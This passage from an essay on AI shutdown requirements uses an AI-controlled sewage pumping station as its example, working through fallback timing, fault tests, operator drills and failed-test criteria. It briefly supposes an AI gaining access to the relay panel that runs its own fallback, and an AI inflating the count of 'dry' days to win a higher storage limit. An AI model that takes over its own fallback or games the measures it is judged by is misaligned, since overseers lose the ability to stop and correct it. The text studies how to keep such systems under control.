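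| Tests | Every month, with a full-length test every year. Also after any change to the pumps, the settings or the AI. |
| Limit on use | The owner reviews the AI if it triggers the fallback more than four times a year. |

The button ends the AI's control and leaves the pumps running. A person whose sleeve is caught in a pump needs a different button, which cuts power to that one pump while the others take over.

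The 300 seconds come from adding up each step in the slowest case:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Level rises from 3.0 metres to the first float switch | 100 |
| Panel waits to make sure that the float isn't just bobbing | 10 |
| Generator starts | 60 |
| First pump reaches full flow | 30 |
| Second pump fails to start, and the spare replaces it | 60 |
| **Total** | **260** |

After 260 seconds, the level has reached at most 4.3 metres. If the first float switch is stuck, the second one adds 20 seconds. The 300-second limit allows a little extra time for ageing equipment and is still 100 seconds before the overflow.

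The same calculation limits what the AI may do. Suppose the owner wants it to store sewage up to 4 metres, with the float switches raised to match, because night-time electricity is cheaper. In a storm, the tank would then overflow 200 seconds after a failure. The fallback would need 160 seconds, or 180 with a stuck float switch. That leaves too little margin, so the owner should keep the existing limit or buy a faster generator. A higher limit on dry days might be acceptable, but a separate flow meter would have to determine which days are dry, because the AI would benefit from counting too many days as dry.

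The required length of the fallback also has to match the fuel available. Lifting 600 litres a second by 15 metres takes about 126 kilowatts if the pumps are 70 percent efficient. A diesel generator burns roughly 0.3 litres per kilowatt-hour, so 24 hours of pumping needs about 900 litres. A station with a 400-litre tank can't meet that requirement, and the owner can find this out before running any tests.

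For the test interval, suppose the fallback develops a hidden fault once in 20 years on average. With monthly tests, the approximation used for safety instrumented systems gives about a one in 480 chance that the fallback fails when needed. With yearly tests, the chance is one in 40. In a town where the AI fails during a storm once a year, yearly testing would lead to an overflow about every 40 years from this cause alone.

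### Triggering the stop from the worst permitted conditions

A test on a quiet morning with the tank nearly empty would pass even if the generator took ten minutes to start, so the tester has to begin with the tank at 3 metres, the mains switched off and one pump disabled. On a dry day, the staff can imitate the first five minutes of storm inflow by closing the inlet gate for about 12 minutes, so that sewage builds up in the pipes, and then opening it again.

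The test must not cause a flood. Staff should stand ready to start the pumps by hand if the level reaches 4.5 metres, and the test fails if they have to. Where even a controlled test would be too dangerous, as with a patient lift, a dummy can replace the patient. If only a simulator is practical, its operators need to check it against the real machine under milder conditions.

Passing twelve monthly tests in a row shows only that the fallback's failure rate is probably below 22 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 passes in a row. The tests mainly find hidden faults so that staff can repair them. Any claim that the fallback works 99.8 percent of the time still depends on data about the relays, switches and pumps.

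### Injecting faults and running the fallback to the end

The tester should next create the failures that the fallback is supposed to handle. Some of them concern the AI and some concern the fallback itself:

| Fault the tester creates | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The AI freezes after ordering all pumps off | The permission expires and the panel takes over |
| The AI keeps sending commands after losing its authority | No pump responds to them |
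| The AI's level sensor stays at 2 metres while the tank fills | A float switch triggers the fallback |
| One float switch sticks | The other triggers it 20 seconds later at most |
| The data network fails | The panel works as before |
| The generator's first attempt to start fails | It tries again, and two pumps still reach full flow in time |

The last row shows a gap in the requirement. If each attempt takes 60 seconds, a second attempt brings the slowest case to 320 seconds, which is 20 seconds over the limit. Without the fault test, the owner might not notice this until a storm cut the power. The owner can keep the generator warm so it starts faster, lower the AI's storage limit, or buy a second generator.

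Testers should then combine faults, because one storm can cause several. Six faults make 15 pairs, and testers can run most of them on a workbench with the pumps disconnected. The pairs that include a loss of power need the real generator.

The annual test runs for the full 72 hours, including 24 hours on diesel. Running a generator for only ten minutes each month reveals little about its cooling, its fuel supply or the condition of the bottom half of the tank. Batteries also need a long test, because they can start a robot's fallback and still run out before it finishes. The test costs money because the owner loses three days of the AI's savings and has to buy fuel. A station that can't afford this once a year probably can't rely on the fallback in a real emergency.

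### Drills with the AI off

Automatic fallbacks still need people. If a relay burns out on the second day, somebody has to run the pumps by hand. At a plant like the Yokkaichi column, where the fallback is a skilled operator, testing the fallback means running a drill.

If the water company employs eight operators and each runs the station by hand for one shift every three months, they cover 32 of the year's 1,095 shifts, and the company gives up about 3 percent of the AI's savings to maintain their skills. Some drills should be unannounced, since the Air France crew had practised for unreliable airspeed and still lost control when it happened at night. New operators should start on dry days, with an experienced colleague beside them.

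A drill also tests whether anybody is there to give the order. Carlucci and colleagues reviewed what AI developers publish about controlling their own internal agents and found nobody named as responsible for pausing, restricting or rerouting an agent. The documents identified one person or body with authority to expand an AI's deployment, but none with authority to reduce it. The companies may have such people and not disclose them. A plant's shutdown requirement should name a role on every shift responsible for ordering a shutdown, and a drill at three in the morning will show whether the person in that role answers the phone.

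Carlucci and colleagues also question whether a 30-minute delay in monitoring is short enough for an agent that changes code quickly. At the pumping station, 30 minutes is more than four times the process safety time, so an alert from the AI supplier's monitoring centre would arrive long after the overflow. They warn that everyday shortcuts gradually weaken safeguards and make them less independent. An engineer might give the AI access to the relay panel for an afternoon's fault-finding and forget to remove it. Repeated tests can catch this if one of them checks the connections as well as the pumps.

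Bystanders also need to know about the stop. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator at a Boston-area station in February 2026 and whose clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it in about two minutes. Two incidents can't prove that the campaign made the difference, but a reminder campaign costs little.

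### What a failed test looks like

Some failures are obvious, such as an overflow or a pump that doesn't start, but a test can also fail when the plant ends up in the right condition. Suppose a tester withdraws the AI's authority, two pumps start after 90 seconds and the level falls as it should, but the log shows that the AI started the second pump. The test has failed because the AI still controlled a pump, and the testers still don't know whether the panel can start it. Testers therefore need a record of which device gave each command, kept where the AI can't alter it.

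A test has also failed if:

- the pumps reached full flow after 310 seconds, even though nothing overflowed;
- a technician had to reset a switch during the test;
- the fallback used a level reading that came through the AI;
- the AI regained control without the named engineer's approval;
- nobody on the duty list could run the station by hand.

Carlucci and colleagues sort requirements into those with evidence of compliance, those with evidence of a violation, and those that remain unknown. An inspector can do the same with each field of the model requirement. Before deployment, "unknown" should count as a failure, because otherwise an owner could pass by never running a 24-hour test of the generator.

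If the fallback fails a test, disconnecting the AI would leave the station with neither. An operator should go to the station at once and either run the pumps by hand or stay beside the AI with the means to take over, until the repaired fallback passes. If no one is available, the AI may have to keep running for a few hours with its storage limit lowered to, say, 1.5 metres, so that the tank takes 700 seconds to overflow in a storm instead of 400. The requirement should set a deadline for this arrangement, since a temporary measure that works can easily last a year.

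### The excuse for never stopping

The great advantage of a plain duty to switch the AI off on demand is that everyone can see whether the operator obeyed. If the duty is to stop "when it is safe to do so", an operator who is making money from the AI can always find a reason to delay, such as a reactor that is too hot or an important customer who is waiting.

Evidence supports this worry. In more than a third of the incidents Perez examined in which the system was not stopped, someone could have stopped it. He also cites a Flight Safety Foundation project that found pilots break off only about 3 percent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to climb away and try again. Those pilots had the training and authority to do so, and their own lives were at risk. A plant manager deciding whether to halt production for a day has weaker reasons to act.

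Companies can also comply with an order in a way that defeats its purpose. After a US court ordered Apple to let app developers link to outside payment pages, Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases, and the court held it in contempt. An operator allowed to design its own "orderly shutdown" could defeat a shutdown requirement in the same way.

A shutdown requirement should treat the AI's authority separately from the plant, as the model requirement does. The AI loses its authority within 2 seconds, with no exceptions and no judgement about timing. The plant gets 300 seconds, because the tank would overflow after 400. If the operator does nothing, the permission expires and the fallback starts anyway, so the operator never has to decide during an emergency that stopping is safe.

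This works only if the operator has already shown that the fallback can take over, so operators should have to show this before deployment. If an operator says at that stage that no safe fallback exists, that is a reason not to connect the AI. If it says so once the AI is running, it should be treated as in breach of the requirement, because it certified the opposite when it asked for permission. Korean law, by contrast, allows someone who receives an emergency shutdown request to refuse for "good cause", so an operator could argue during an emergency that no safe fallback exists.

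Operators will then try to get generous time limits. Anyone with a calculator can check the pumping station's 400 seconds. If a chemical company claims its plant needs three days to cool down, the regulator needs an independent engineer to repeat the calculation, and should ask why a smaller batch or more cooling wouldn't shorten the time. The limit should also start when the order is given. If it starts only when the operator agrees that an orderly shutdown has begun, the operator can delay indefinitely.

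If the fallback may be compromised, for example because the AI has gained access to the relay panel, waiting for an orderly handover might be worse than losing the plant. The requirement should therefore state in advance the consequences of the fastest possible stop. At this station, cutting all power sends sewage into the river within 7 minutes in a storm and within about 22 minutes on a dry day, so the staff should warn people downstream before they do it. A public authority that knows these consequences can decide to accept them, and the operator can't later argue that nobody understood them.

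This is a heavy burden on operators, and for some machines it would be excessive. If the fallback failed in a greenhouse where an AI controls the blinds, the grower might lose a few tomatoes, so a one-page requirement and a yearly test would be enough. Where people could be hurt, operators should count the cost of the tests as part of the cost of using the AI, along with the fuel and the three days of lost savings.
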